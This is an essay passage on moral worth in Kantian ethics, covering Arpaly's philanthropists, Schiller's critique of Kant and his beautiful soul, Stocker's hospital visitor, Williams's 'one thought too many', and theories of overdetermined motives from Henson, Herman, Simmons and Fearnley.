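Arpaly thinks Kant noticed a real difference between his philanthropists but explained it wrongly. She imagines one person who cares so deeply about others, or about a duty she rightly recognises towards them, that she would go on helping through a severe depression. Another helps only while she is not preoccupied with serious troubles of her own. Arpaly agrees with Kant that the first deserves more praise. On her reading, Kant would say that the first acts from duty and the second from inclination, which he regards as a basically hedonistic motive. Arpaly replies that both may be acting for the same moral reasons, and that the first cares more.

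Arpaly compares this to exercise. Two people may go to the gym for their health, and one of them may give up as soon as life becomes difficult. We wouldn't conclude that she had been going for some other reason, only that her concern for her health was weaker. The fair-weather philanthropist may feel some satisfaction after helping, but inferring that she helped for the sake of that feeling requires a rather extreme view of human psychology. Arpaly distinguishes her from Kant's happy philanthropist and Jane Austen's Emma, who do good for the pleasure it gives them.

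This rereading depends on separating how much people care from how much they feel. When Arpaly is thirsty, she feels her desire for a soda more intensely than her concern for her friends, though she cares far more about her friends. Grief could similarly numb a man's feelings for others without destroying his concern for them. Kant is entitled to stipulate, as he does, that his grieving man acts solely from duty. But if lasting concern for others could move a numb man to help them, his lack of warm feelings doesn't make duty the only possible explanation of what he does.

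Arpaly adds a third helper, the capricious philanthropist, who wakes on a Sunday morning to a call from a charity. She thinks "Oh, why not?" and makes a donation if her credit card is close enough to the bed. Arpaly doesn't deny that the philanthropist gives for moral reasons. She compares her to someone who asks for milk instead of cream with her chocolate cake for the sake of her health. Both concerns are genuine but not very serious. The donation deserves little praise because it depends more on the phone call and the position of the card than on how deeply the philanthropist cares.

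The comparison extends to people who fail to help. Being charitable in the middle of a great sorrow takes a lot of concern, so someone who fails to do it shows little indifference to others. Someone who is uncharitable while cheerful shows much more indifference. This fits how we ordinarily excuse minor wrongs because a person was under stress. Arpaly can explain the praise and the excuse in the same way, which counts in favour of her account.

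It may seem unfair to give the fair-weather philanthropist less credit for helping today because she would stay at home if she were grieving. Isserow suspects that a theory like Arpaly's gives too much weight to what people would have done in other circumstances. Arpaly can reply, using Isserow's own point about the audience at the rapids, that what the woman would do in grief is only evidence of how much she cares now. That seems a reasonable reply, though anyone who separates moral worth from virtue, as Herman and Markovits do, could still say that deeper concern counts in favour of the helper's character and not of this particular action.

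Arpaly departs furthest from Kant over the man with the cold temperament, whom she calls the misanthropic philanthropist and to whom Kant gave the highest worth of all. Both he and the grieving man have to force themselves to help others, but the grieving man's concern is strong enough to move him despite his sorrow, whereas the cold man's is barely enough to move him at the best of times. Following the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, Arpaly takes this as a sign that the cold man is half-hearted. Perhaps he cares about others just enough to wish that he cared more, or perhaps some disdain for humankind weakens the effect of his concern. Either way, in her view, he deserves less praise than he would without his misanthropy.

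The label does not fit Kant's description perfectly. A man who bears his own pain patiently and expects the same of others need not despise them, and he might be half-hearted about people while caring wholeheartedly about doing his duty. Arpaly acknowledges that Kant says too little about him to settle the matter, since a person can seem cold or feel indifferent for many reasons that are not morally alike. She also allows that a half-hearted philanthropist may be trying seriously to become a better person, and that this effort is praiseworthy in itself.

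## The friend who helps gladly and the visitor who comes from duty

Kant's philanthropist earns esteem only after grief has extinguished his sympathy, and readers have often concluded that Kant wanted people to do their duty without enjoying it. The German poet Friedrich Schiller expressed this idea in a famous epigram. A man says he gladly serves his friends but unfortunately enjoys it, so he doubts that he is virtuous. He is told that he must try to despise them and then do with aversion what duty commands.

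The epigram attributes to Kant the view that an action has moral worth only if the agent does not want to do it. Most scholars regard this as a caricature. Kant does hold that a dutiful action lacks moral worth if inclination alone produces it, so the man has some reason to worry, since pleasure may be all that moves him. But he gets the wrong advice, because on Kant's view he needs a commitment to helping his friends that doesn't depend on the pleasure, and he could have that while still enjoying himself.

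The British Kant scholar H. J. Paton dismissed the epigram as "poor poetry and worse criticism". In *Dispute with Kant*, Beiser (2005) argues that Paton and the many Kantians who followed him mistook its target. The epigram belongs to the *Xenien*, a series of satirical couplets that Schiller published with Goethe in 1796, and on Beiser's reading it mocks a common misreading of Kant rather than Kant himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Friedrich Schiller*, too, Schiller almost certainly did not believe that Kant thought duty and inclination incompatible.

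The order of the texts supports this. Schiller published his considered criticism in *On Grace and Dignity* in 1793, and Kant answered it the following year. The joke came later, after Schiller had read Kant's reply and written to assure Kant that he had only meant to correct a widespread misinterpretation.

### The beautiful soul

Schiller agreed with Kant more than his reputation suggests. In a letter of December 1793 he wrote that on the chief points of morality he thought "completely like a Kantian". He accepted that an action is moral only if we do it out of respect for the moral law, and that no inclination, however refined, can replace this respect. In the essay he explains that Kant preferred examples in which duty and inclination conflict because only then can we be sure of the motive.

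Schiller complains that Kant contrasted duty and inclination so harshly that a feeble mind might be tempted to look for moral perfection in "a dark and monkish asceticism". He partly excuses this because Kant's contemporaries confused morality with happiness and needed a shock, which is why Kant became "the Draco of his age", after the Athenian lawgiver notorious for his severity. But Schiller asks why Kant cared only for the servants, and what the children of the house had done wrong. Some people have generous feelings they need not be ashamed of, and Kant's way of writing makes these feelings seem as suspect as greed. It also makes morality seem servile. Rational beings are supposed to give themselves the moral law, but when it appears only as a command, it looks like a foreign law that they obey out of fear.

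Schiller describes three ways reason and feeling can be related in a person. Reason may suppress feeling, which he compares to a strict monarch keeping his subjects under surveillance, or feeling may overthrow reason, which he compares to mob rule. He prefers a third condition, in which the two agree, and he defines virtue as "an inclination to duty". He calls someone who has reached this harmony a beautiful soul. Such a person performs even painful duties as easily as if by instinct, and grace is the outward expression of the harmony.

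Schiller finds this ideal attractive, but he also argues that it makes good conduct more secure. He writes that an enemy we have merely knocked down can get up again, whereas one with whom we have made peace is no longer a threat. Similarly, a person who does her duty only by suppressing her feelings has to suppress them every time, and one day she may fail. Kant had called good conduct precarious when it depends on inclination, and Schiller points out that it is also precarious when inclination always opposes it.

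Beiser thinks Schiller can consistently accept that only duty gives an action moral worth and also recommend an inclination to duty. Schiller means an inclination that people acquire through moral education, unlike the natural good temper of Kant's philanthropist, and it concerns how they act, not why. Beiser imagines two men, Bloggs and Jones, who both visit a sick friend because they want to do their duty, Bloggs resentfully and Jones happily. They have the same motive, so Jones's good mood does not contaminate it. Beiser adds that Schiller requires grace for a moral character, not for a moral action. Bloggs's visit can have moral worth, but if he does everything resentfully, he isn't a virtuous man.

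This interpretation fits most of the essay, including Schiller's claim that human beings are meant to be moral beings and not just to perform single moral actions. But it is hard to reconcile with his claim that we cannot count any particular action of a beautiful soul as a merit, because satisfying an instinct is never meritorious. If such a person acted from duty, but cheerfully, as Jones does, her actions should earn as much credit as his. Schiller seems to think that her trained inclination now moves her in place of duty. If so, the man who gladly serves his friends might deserve no moral credit for any of his favours, yet we could admire him more than Bloggs for being the kind of person who does them easily.

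### Kant's reply

Kant replied in a note he added to the second edition of *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* in 1794. He praised Schiller's essay as the work of a master and said that they agreed on the most important principles, but he refused to make grace part of the concept of duty. He argued that duty involves absolute necessity, since a person must do the action whether she likes it or not, while grace involves freedom from constraint. He wrote that the Graces, the goddesses of charm whom Schiller had invoked, keep a respectful distance when duty alone is the topic.

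Virtue is different because it is a settled disposition to do one's duty, and a disposition can have a temperament. Kant thinks it obvious that the temperament of virtue is courageous and joyful rather than fearful and dejected. In his view, a slavish frame of mind always involves a hidden hatred of the moral law. Happiness in doing one's duty is a sign of genuine virtue, and without some joy a person can never be certain that she has come to love the good.

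This is a clever answer to the charge of servility, because Kant agrees that grudging obedience is servile and denies that he ever recommended it. He also goes much further than in the *Groundwork*, where a helper's enjoyment made his motive harder to identify, by treating joy as evidence of virtue. The two claims are compatible if there are two kinds of pleasure, which Kant distinguishes in the preface to the second part of the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). One kind comes before the thought of the moral law and can move a person without it, while the other comes only from having acted for the sake of the law. If the man in the epigram helps his friends because he enjoys their company, his pleasure is no evidence of virtue. But Kant would take it as a good sign if the man were also pleased to find that he had been a loyal friend when it was inconvenient.

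These pleasures may look much the same from outside, and perhaps feel much the same from inside. Kant doubted how well we can know ourselves, so he should have hesitated to treat a happy heart as a reliable sign of virtue.

The *Metaphysics of Morals* also gives feeling a larger practical role. Its duty to cultivate sympathy requires people to seek out the places where the poor live, and not to shun sickrooms or debtors' prisons to spare themselves painful feelings. A man who followed the epigram's advice and tried to despise his friends would violate this duty. Kant even wants virtuous people to have the "ever cheerful heart" that he associates with Epicurus, the Greek philosopher of pleasure. Beiser suspects that Schiller's remark about monks stung Kant into saying more about the pleasures of morality, though Beiser admits that the evidence is circumstantial, and Kant had already described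 a liking for one's duty as an ideal in 1788.

### What still divided them

In public both men were polite, but Kant criticised Schiller severely in his lectures on ethics, where he continued to deny that there could be grace in fulfilling a duty. Schiller told one friend that Kant's reply had not satisfied him, and told another that he was a Kantian only when defending Kant against misunderstandings.

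Scholars disagree about what the remaining dispute was. In a 1997 article, Jeffrey Gauthier took it to concern moral psychology. Beiser objects that Gauthier's reconstruction makes the cooperation of feeling part of moral action as such, and so leaves no place for the second half of Schiller's essay, which is about dignity. Sometimes duty demands a sacrifice that no amount of education could make pleasant. Schiller does not expect anyone to make such a sacrifice gracefully, and thinks we would be suspicious of a person who did. In his view, a person in this situation shows dignity by doing her duty while she suffers.

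Sommer (2016), in *Beauty, Grace and Morality in Schiller's 'On Grace and Dignity'*, also denies that Schiller was trying to refute the foundations of Kant's ethics. Reconciling duty and inclination presupposes that they are distinct, so Schiller had to accept Kant's separation of them before proposing to overcome it. Klemme agrees that Schiller does not distance himself from Kant in the section on dignity, but he thinks the section on grace criticises the theory itself. Kant builds the concept of duty out of an opposition between freedom and nature, which leaves no room for grace. Kant's note gives Klemme some support, since Kant says there that duty and grace contradict each other. If Schiller had objected only to Kant's tone, Kant could have answered him more simply.

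Beiser argues that Schiller broke with Kant in the *Aesthetic Letters* of 1795 over the highest good, meaning what makes a human life complete. Schiller says that people can be at odds with themselves in two ways, as savages whose feelings rule their principles or as barbarians whose principles destroy their feelings. He wants education to develop the whole personality, with feeling and individuality valued for their own sake. Kant also wants people to cultivate sympathy, but only because it helps to make them moral. Both would send a young man to visit the sick to train his character, but Schiller would also hope that the visit enlarged his life. Beiser thinks Schiller's ideal is the better one, and insists that the two never disagreed about the moral worth of actions.

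Some critics turn the charge of rigidity against Schiller, arguing that his idea of morality is stricter than Kant's. The criticism has some merit. Kant's cold-hearted man can do everything morality requires by helping people, however little he feels for them. Schiller would add that the man lacks virtue until he helps gladly, and people can't make themselves glad at will. Schiller can answer that complete harmony is an ideal nobody fully attains, and that those who fall short of it can still have dignity. But dignity belongs to cases of real suffering, so this answer hardly covers a man who is merely bored by other people and visits them anyway.

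### The hospital visitor

Modern critics of duty have asked how such a visit feels to the person visited. In *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories* (1976), Michael Stocker asks the reader to imagine being in hospital, restless and bored after a long illness, when an acquaintance visits again. You thank him for travelling across town and tell him what a good friend he is. He replies that he always tries to do his duty. You assume he is being modest, but as you talk it becomes clear that he means it literally. He came because he thought he should, or perhaps because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more, and not because of you or your friendship.

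Most people would find this deflating, even if the visitor were as cheerful as Beiser's Jones. So Kant's reply to Schiller, that a virtuous man is glad to do his duty, doesn't remove the difficulty, because the patient was hoping that the visitor would be glad to see *him*. Utilitarians have the same problem if their visitor comes to produce as much happiness as possible. Stocker complains more generally that these theories separate the reasons they offer from the motives a good life requires. They can count friendship as valuable, but somebody moved only by the considerations they recommend would not have any friends.

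The example doesn't obviously show that the visit lacks moral worth. The patient is disappointed because the man he took for a friend is not much of one, but someone can fail as a friend and still deserve moral credit. If a stranger spent every Saturday with lonely patients because he thought the healthy owed it to the sick, few people would find his visits worthless, and a patient who complained that the stranger wasn't fond of him would be asking a lot. So the case may show that friendship requires motives other than duty, without showing that duty is a bad motive or that it earns no esteem.

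A defender of duty can also question whether coming from duty and coming for the patient's sake are alternatives. A visitor who says "I came because it was my duty" might mean that he had an obligation to discharge and that visiting this patient happened to discharge it. Or he might mean "I couldn't leave you here on your own after everything you did for me". The second visitor thinks of the duty as something he owes to this particular person, and he would not feel that he had done it if he had cheered up the man in the next bed instead. His sense of duty is a way of being concerned about the patient. Stocker's visitor sounds like the first, which accounts for much of the example's effect.

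The defence has its limits, because people can owe things to those they don't like. A man might visit his estranged father out of this kind of personal obligation, and his father might still wish he had come out of love.

### One thought too many

Bernard Williams makes a more specific objection in *Persons, Character, and Morality* (reprinted in a 1981 collection). He discusses a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Some moral theorists would look for a principle that permits him to favour her. Williams thinks that a husband who relied on such a principle would have "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that his motivating thought, fully spelled out, would be that she was his wife, without the further thought that in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife.

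Williams's complaint is about the husband's whole motive, including the parts he has no time to put into words, rather than about hesitation. If he jumps in at once to save his drowning wife, but only because he concluded years ago that husbands may do this sort of thing, the unwanted thought is still part of his motive.

Isserow distinguishes this objection from Stocker's. The hospital visitor seems to treat the patient merely as an occasion for doing his duty. Williams's husband may want to save his wife for her own sake, but he goes wrong by making this depend on permission. In Isserow's version of the objection, some human gestures are valuable because they bypass conscience altogether, so the motive of duty would remove the moral worth they might otherwise have had.

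The example does not support a claim that strong. The husband with the extra thought is less loving than we would like, and perhaps a little ridiculous. But he rescues his drowning wife because he cares both about her and about doing no wrong, and neither concern is discreditable. Isserow allows that a concern for morality can detract from an act of love, but finds it bizarre to suppose that it could leave the act with no moral worth.

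### The charge of fetishism

Michael Smith raised a further objection in *The Moral Problem* (1994), as part of an argument about how moral judgements motivate people. Suppose you have decided to vote for one party because you think it right, and a friend convinces you that it would be right to vote for another. If you are a good person, you will normally become motivated to vote for the other party. Smith thinks the new judgement can itself produce this motivation. His opponents hold that a judgement about what is right motivates only people who have some separate desire, and Smith argues that this desire would have to be concern for morality *de dicto*.

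Smith objects that good people care directly about such things as honesty, justice and the welfare of their children and friends. If all their motives came from a desire to do what is right, they would care about their children only because it was right to do so, as someone might care about money only for what it buys. Smith calls this a fetish, or a moral vice.

The charge of fetishism is convincing against somebody whose only basic concern is to do what is right. It is weaker against a person who also loves her children. She doesn't have to derive either concern from the other, and her concern to do right becomes useful when love alone gives no clear guidance, as may happen when two of her children need her at once or when an ailing parent wants to die and asks for her help. It would be strange to accuse her of fetishism for worrying about getting it right. A tired friend might go to the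 hospital out of the same concern on the one evening when he would much rather stay at home. Arpaly's Diana de Dicto, who would do nearly anything that a clever teacher persuaded her was right, shows the danger of relying on this concern by itself.

Smith's objection casts doubt on the view that only actions done from duty have moral worth. A mother who gets up at night because her sick child is crying does not seem to need any further motive for her action to have moral worth. The objection does not show, and was not meant to show, that actions done from duty lack moral worth.

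### Duty as a filter

This is one reason why some Kantians let duty merely regulate what people do from other motives. They call duty in this role a secondary motive. A primary motive is the consideration that moves someone to act, and she would usually mention it if asked why she did it. If duty can be a secondary motive, the visitor can come to the hospital out of affection and still count as acting from duty in the background.

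Isserow's main example is Beth, who is helping her friend John move house. Her primary motives are that he needs help and that she promised to help him. She also has medical training, and if rescuers at a nearby disaster needed doctors, her secondary motive would make her stop helping John.

One can think of this secondary motive as a filter. Marcia Baron suggests that people should pass their emotional responses through a filter instead of acting on them with no thought of what is right. Philip Stratton-Lake builds a theory of moral worth on a similar idea. He holds that Beth's help has moral worth if and only if she acts for the reasons that make it right, such as her promise, and has a secondary motive that disposes her to act on those reasons only if she judges the action to be right.

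This leaves plenty of room for affection, but it does not quite satisfy Williams, because Beth's help still has to pass a moral test. If John hoped she would come without first considering whether it was right, he will be disappointed, even if she did not let it show.

Isserow thinks the objection now looks doubtful. John's need is not a good reason to help him in all circumstances, and affection can give people moral blind spots. If Beth would have helped him move no matter what was happening elsewhere, that would be worse. The philosopher Susan Wolf partly disagrees. She argues that people who commit in advance to helping their loved ones only when it is permissible have already compromised those relationships, because they are prepared to forsake the people they love whenever morality requires it. Isserow replies that this may be a reason not to want a filter in one's life, but not a reason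 to deny moral worth to people who have one.

Isserow objects that the theory requires the filter for moral worth. Young children may not understand right and wrong well enough to test their actions this way, yet a small boy who gives his biscuit to a crying friend seems to deserve real praise, not just the kind adults give to encourage good behaviour. Stratton-Lake could reply that only mature moral agents can perform morally worthy actions. Isserow admits that this dispute is hard to settle, though the judgement that the boy deserves praise seems more secure than the theory that conflicts with it.

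### Duty as a bodyguard

On another model, duty is like a bodyguard who sleeps until there is a threat. Isserow suggests imagining a wire tied to his toe. Beth doesn't check whether helping John is permissible, and would think about it only if something seemed wrong. Philip Pettit gives the example of a decent person who will help a friend move apartments without a second thought, but will stop and think if asked to help move a body. In a 1987 paper, Paul Benson defended a theory of moral worth that seems to be of this type.

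This deals with Williams's objection much better, since Beth's conscience plays no part when nothing is wrong. But Isserow argues that her conscience then has nothing to do with the credit she deserves. Isserow compares the bodyguard to Don, who leaves Beth to do all the work on their joint university project. When it gets a high mark, he assures her that he would have stepped in if she had fallen ill. This may be true, but it doesn't entitle him to any credit. Beth's inactive conscience seems equally irrelevant to what she did for John.

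The comparison shows that the bodyguard does not explain why Beth deserves credit, but it doesn't quite show that she could deserve credit without one. A runner may have to be drug-free to deserve her medal, even though that isn't what made her fast. Benson could say that a standing commitment to morality is a similar condition, which rules out the possibility that Beth acted rightly by luck.

Isserow has another argument against requiring, as Benson does, a commitment strong enough to overcome the motives that might lead a person to act wrongly in other situations: very few people have one. Someone who holds a stranger's baby while the stranger boards a train might have refused if she had been wearing an expensive blouse. Refusing would have been wrong, but she wasn't wearing one, and she did help. In another case, Don, who is almost always selfish, hears a child crying in a building that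 is about to collapse. He tells himself that it isn't his child and that he is no firefighter, but when the crying gets louder, he runs in and saves her out of compassion. It would be absurd to deny him credit for the rescue because he is usually so selfish. Some people might even give him more credit because it was so hard for him, although on Arpaly's view the difficulty could also be a sign of how little he cares.

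Baron's considered view avoids these objections because it concerns a person's conduct over a lifetime rather than her motive on one occasion. The commitment to duty is more than an alarm, because it also leads someone to reflect on how she ought to live and to revise her plans if they seem wrong. A novelist who wanted to explain fully why Beth visited John might well mention this commitment, even if Beth never thought about duty that day. Isserow accepts that it is therefore less irrelevant than a sleeping bodyguard, and that a judgement on someone's whole conduct can reasonably set a high standard. Baron's view is a Kantian version of Schiller's distinction between moral actions and moral beings, though her good person has a steady commitment to duty where his has a harmonious soul.

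But a standard for whole lives cannot distinguish Don's rescue from the times he does the right thing to get ahead. His character is equally poor each time, yet he deserves credit only for the rescue. Isserow adds that bad people who improve usually begin with isolated actions like this one, so we have reason to recognise such actions.

Isserow favours a pluralist view, on which either the motive of duty or a more concrete concern, such as the wish to relieve a friend's burden, can give an action moral worth. The friend who helps gladly can then deserve credit without having to lose his affection for his friends. The hospital visitor can deserve credit too, though Isserow allows that some actions from duty would have had more moral worth if they had come from personal concern, and his visit may be one of them. The patient has certainly lost something, but he may have lost a friend, and it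 isn't obvious that the visitor should get less moral credit for that.

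## The helper with two sufficient motives

A man who visits a friend in hospital may be fond of him and may also believe that he ought to go, and either motive might have been enough to make him go. Philosophers call an action overdetermined when the agent has two or more motives for it, each enough by itself to produce it. Such actions are probably common, since decent people often like doing what they ought to do. They are difficult for theories of moral worth because the man would have visited even if he had never thought about duty, so the motive that is supposed to earn him credit made no difference to whether he went.

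Kant's examples don't settle whether helping has moral worth when sympathy and duty would each have been enough to motivate it. His philanthropist helps from sympathy alone before his grief and from duty alone after it. Because both motives change, comparing the two actions can't show whether the later one has moral worth simply because duty moves him or also because sympathy does not. To find out which, we would need Kant's verdict on a philanthropist who enjoys helping, believes he must help, and would have helped for either reason, but Kant never describes such a person.

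### Henson's two models

Richard Henson tried to supply the missing verdict in *What Kant Might Have Said* (1979). As the Kant scholar Gary Banham explains in *Richard Henson and Kant on Moral Worth* (2011), Henson separates the question of what it means to say that an action had moral worth from that of when someone counts as acting from duty. Henson finds two models in Kant and names them after military documents: the battle citation, which commends a soldier for winning a particular fight, and the fitness report, which records that an officer is in good condition for service.

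On the battle-citation model, an action has moral worth only if respect for duty was the sole motive. On the fitness-report model, respect for duty must have been present and strong enough to produce the action by itself, whatever other motives the person had. The hospital visitor's action therefore has moral worth on the fitness-report model but not on the battle-citation model.

Henson finds the battle citation in the *Groundwork*, where the philanthropist's action first has genuine moral worth when he acts "without any inclination". He finds the fitness report in the Doctrine of Virtue, the part of the *Metaphysics of Morals* about the ends people ought to have. A duty of virtue requires a person to adopt an end, such as other people's happiness, and someone who hasn't adopted it hasn't performed the duty. If he has adopted it, also enjoying the pursuit does no harm. Henson concludes that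 the two works are inconsistent, and thinks this is because Kant paid too little attention to overdetermination.

The battle citation looks like the view that Schiller's epigram ridicules. Henson replies that the joke works only if Kant held both that a cooperating inclination removes an action's moral worth and that failing to perform actions with moral worth is a moral defect. On Henson's reading, the *Groundwork* contains only the first claim and the Doctrine of Virtue only the second. A soldier who spends a quiet year in barracks wins no medals, but nobody blames him for it or expects him to go looking for a battle. Likewise, the visitor has no duty to seek out a situation where duty would be his only motive.

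This is a good answer to the charge that Kant wanted people to despise their friends, but it doesn't make the verdict on the visitor more attractive. He would have come even if he didn't like the patient, yet he gets no esteem because he does. Nicol (2000), in *The Fate of Overdetermined Actions in Barbara Herman's Analysis*, adds that if only duty unaided by inclination can earn credit, then credit depends partly on luck. People can't choose their inclinations, and Kant didn't want moral worth to depend on what they can't choose.

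### Herman's objections and her own answer

Barbara Herman wrote her 1981 paper partly in reply to Henson, and she thinks neither of his models is what Kant had in mind. According to Banham's *Barbara Herman and Kant on Moral Worth* (2011), she objects to the battle citation because Henson generalises too much from one example. Kant's subject in that part of the *Groundwork* is the good will, and he uses his examples to show what goes wrong when people do their duty from other motives. On her reading, grief matters only because it ends the philanthropist's reliance on a motive that agreed with duty by chance.

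Herman objects to the fitness report because "sufficient" can mean two things. One is that duty would have produced the action without the other motive. Suppose a shopkeeper would charge fair prices from duty if profit were not at stake, but would cheat if cheating paid. Today honesty is profitable, so both motives favour the fair price and each is enough. Herman points out that "the same configuration of moral and nonmoral motives" could lead him to act wrongly when circumstances changed. So he acts rightly today partly by luck, which was also her complaint about sympathy.

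Alternatively, "sufficient" might mean that duty would have produced the action even if the other motive had opposed it. This reading excludes the shopkeeper, but the fitness report then differs from the battle citation only in not requiring an actual conflict between the motives. It also turns moral worth into something like virtue, since an action would earn credit only if the person's sense of duty could overcome any motive that might oppose it. Herman thinks a person can deserve credit for what she does today even if she would have failed in harder circumstances.

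These two objections are in tension. Herman rejects the weak reading because the shopkeeper might act wrongly if circumstances changed, but she rejects the strong reading because what someone would do in changed circumstances shouldn't decide the worth of what she did. Herman's requirement that duty actually produce the action reconciles them. On the weak reading, duty may have been as inactive today as the sleeping bodyguard. If duty did produce the action, a later failure shows only that another motive determined what she did that time.

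Herman herself holds that duty must be the motive a person acts on, whatever else that person feels. She distinguishes incentives from motives. An incentive is anything that inclines someone to act, and it becomes a motive only when she takes it as a reason for acting and includes it in her maxim. A judge may be fond enough of a man to rule in his favour for that reason alone, yet do so purely because the law is on his side. Herman writes that Kant's doctrine can accept overdetermination "with respect to incentives, not motives".

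The philosopher Noa Latham objects that it makes no sense for a person to hold several motives for an action and yet be motivated by only one of them, as Ferguson reports in *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*. The dispute may be partly about words. Kahn notes in *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good* that Herman uses "motive" only for what determines the action, so she would agree that a motive that doesn't determine anything is a contradiction in terms. But the case of the judge suggests a real difference here, whatever we call it.

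Nicol's complaint is harder to answer. Herman has dealt with people who feel an inclination but don't act on it, but the hospital visitor may go *because* he misses his friend and also because he thinks he ought to, and treat each as a good enough reason. Herman says that a nonmoral motive in the maxim rules out moral worth, so his visit has none. Nicol observes that a greedy shopkeeper who resists temptation out of duty would then do something of moral worth, while a kind one who was fair from both duty and kindness would not. It is reasonable to ask a judge to keep her affections out of her reasons, because impartiality is part of her job, but Stocker's patient was disappointed because his visitor had done so.

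### Worthy people and worthy actions

Simmons (1989), in *Kant on Moral Worth*, thinks that both Henson and Herman miss a distinction between the worth of an action and the worth of a person. On Simmons's account, an action has worth if and only if it is done from duty. Simmons calls this the genesis model because it concerns how the action came about. A person has worth on a given occasion if and only if she has adopted the appropriate moral maxim. Simmons calls this the fitness model, after Henson's model of the same name, though the two differ.

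A person can have moral worth even when she performs no morally worthy action. Bad luck may prevent her from doing what she intends, or duty may require nothing of her just then. She may even act wrongly from weakness and condemn herself for it. Some duties also leave room for choice. The duty to promote other people's happiness, for example, requires us to adopt that end, but not to pursue it at every opportunity. Simmons mentions a beneficent woman who feeds her child out of love. She would have done it on principle if love had failed, but because love is what moved her, her action has no moral worth, even though she does.

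Under Simmons's distinction, if the hospital visitor is committed to duty, he is morally worthy that evening, whichever motive took him to the hospital, and his affection is no reason to doubt it. Whether the visit itself has worth still depends on whether he made it from duty, but the distinction makes that question less urgent.

Simmons also changes what it takes for the moral motive to be sufficient. In *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason*, Kant says that everyone has both the moral law and self-love as incentives, and that a person is good or evil depending on which she makes the condition of the other. She can't put both first, because an unrestricted commitment to the law rules out an unrestricted commitment to oneself. So a shopkeeper may have two motives that would each be enough, but only one can take priority. If her maxim is really "I shall always act honestly, except when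 the profit motive says not to", neither she nor her fair price has any moral worth, even if she would have charged it today with no profit in view. If her maxim is to be honest without exception, her interest in profit is harmless. It doesn't bring about the fair price, and she would charge that price even if overcharging were more profitable.

Simmons thinks Henson and Herman both make the mistake of picturing duty as a pull that competes with other pulls. On this reading, people don't adopt a maxim by degrees. That may be faithful to Kant, but it is a demanding standard. A shopkeeper who would never cheat a child for pennies, but might for a fortune, seems to have adopted a maxim that includes that exception. Simmons can reply that the shopkeeper may only be weak, and that her shame afterwards would show she was committed to honesty. But it would often be hard, perhaps even for the person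 herself, to tell whether she is a weak person with a good maxim or a fairly strong one whose maxim allows exceptions.

### The politician at the food bank

This problem also arises for the right-reasons thesis, which gives credit for acting on the reasons that make an action right. Unlike the Kantian view, which insists on duty, the thesis has no difficulty with affection for a friend, but it does when the other motive is self-interest. Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, imagines a politician who volunteers at a food bank both because she wants to relieve the suffering of people less fortunate than herself and because she knows it will help her career. Either motive alone would have been enough to make her volunteer.

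Fearnley considers three views, which she calls All, None and Some. According to All, every overdetermined action has moral worth as long as one of the motives is a response to the right reasons. The right-reasons thesis seems to imply All, since it doesn't restrict a person's other motives. Its defenders have hardly discussed the matter. Julia Markovits says in a footnote that nonmoral motives may be acceptable if the agent is also "fully motivated" by the reasons that justify the act, but she doesn't explain what full motivation is.

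Herman's objection to the weak reading of "sufficient" also applies to All. Suppose the politician had backed welfare cuts that sent more people to food banks, and on the morning of her visit she learns that the newspapers plan to call her a hypocrite instead of praising her. If she would then stay at home, it was partly luck that her two motives ever supported the same act. Ferguson suggests a gentler test, asking what she would do if the press ignored her. Fearnley defends the harsher test, arguing that because the politician treats her career as a reason to volunteer, it is fair to ask what she does when her career is a reason not to.

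According to the view called None, no overdetermined action has moral worth. Philip Stratton-Lake accepted it, somewhat reluctantly, because he saw no way to separate the lucky cases from the others. Fearnley finds it too strict, since it would rule out credit for someone who helps a friend move house both because she promised to and because she enjoys it.

That leaves Some, and Fearnley specifies which ones by adding a condition to the right-reasons thesis. A person deserves praise for doing the right thing if she did it for the right-making reasons and would also have done it for those reasons in a range of other normal circumstances. The more such circumstances there are, the more praise she deserves. If the politician's concern for hungry people is "fleeting and feeble", and she would stay away on many ordinary occasions when volunteering did nothing for her career, she gets no credit.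 If her concern would usually lead her to volunteer on such occasions, she gets credit, and her ambition doesn't count against her.

Fearnley counts a circumstance as "normal" if it is statistically common and also fits our norms about how things are supposed to go. A circumstance can be only slightly different from the actual one without being normal. Aisha, who runs a marathon for charity, would have dropped out if she had tripped on a shoelace at the start and broken her ankle. That could easily have happened, but it would be absurd to think less of her run because of it. Broken ankles on the starting line are rare, so the circumstance isn't normal. The politician's likely response to a hostile story is relevant because such stories are common and we think the press ought to scrutinise politicians.

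Fearnley's test handles several of the stock objections, including Isserow's overdevoted parents. It requires only that an agent would do the same right thing in other circumstances where it remained right, and the parents would. But Herman's museum helper would also pass, because helping the thief was never right, so the test does not address the danger that first made Herman suspicious of sympathy.

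What is normal also depends on where people live. Two politicians might care equally about the hungry and have the same ambitions, but live in countries where the press treats such visits very differently. On Fearnley's definition, one might earn credit and the other none, though their motives are the same. Fearnley says at the end of the paper that the counterfactuals only help us to measure how robust a motive is, and do not themselves give an action its worth. That is more plausible, but her definition makes the counterfactuals a condition of praise, and it isn't obvious that the two claims are consistent.

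Henson's contrast between battles and fitness reappears when Fearnley asks how much praise people deserve. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder measure it by the strength of the good desire that an action manifests. Fearnley imagines two colleagues who each give a £500 bonus to UNICEF. Kirke paces about for hours before his desire to do good, with a strength of 50, outweighs his desire to keep the money, at 49. Lola's desire to do good has a strength of only 40, but she has no opposing desire and gives at once. By Arpaly and Schroeder's measure, Kirke deserves more praise. Fearnley thinks it wrong to penalise Lola for not being tempted, and would ask instead how often each would still give if they were hungry, irritable or unable to find their bank details.

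Fearnley then imagines that Lola's ceiling falls in and kills her just before she clicks to send the money. Lola would have given in every normal circumstance, but she never actually gave. Fearnley wonders whether we should drop the requirement that a person actually do the right thing. With Simmons's distinction, we can take the less drastic view that Lola was as worthy as anyone could wish, but there is no action of hers to praise.

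### The student who takes calculus

All these theories concern whether the good motive was enough by itself. Arpaly describes someone whose good motive was not enough, but who still seems to deserve something for it. Her example builds on Christine Korsgaard's observation that we tend to become cynical when a student says he is taking calculus for the intellectual challenge and we then find out that his college requires it. Arpaly imagines a different student, who has always wanted to study calculus but was afraid that she wasn't good enough. At college she learns that she must take one of a few courses, including calculus. She picks it, and is both frightened by the requirement and thankful for it.

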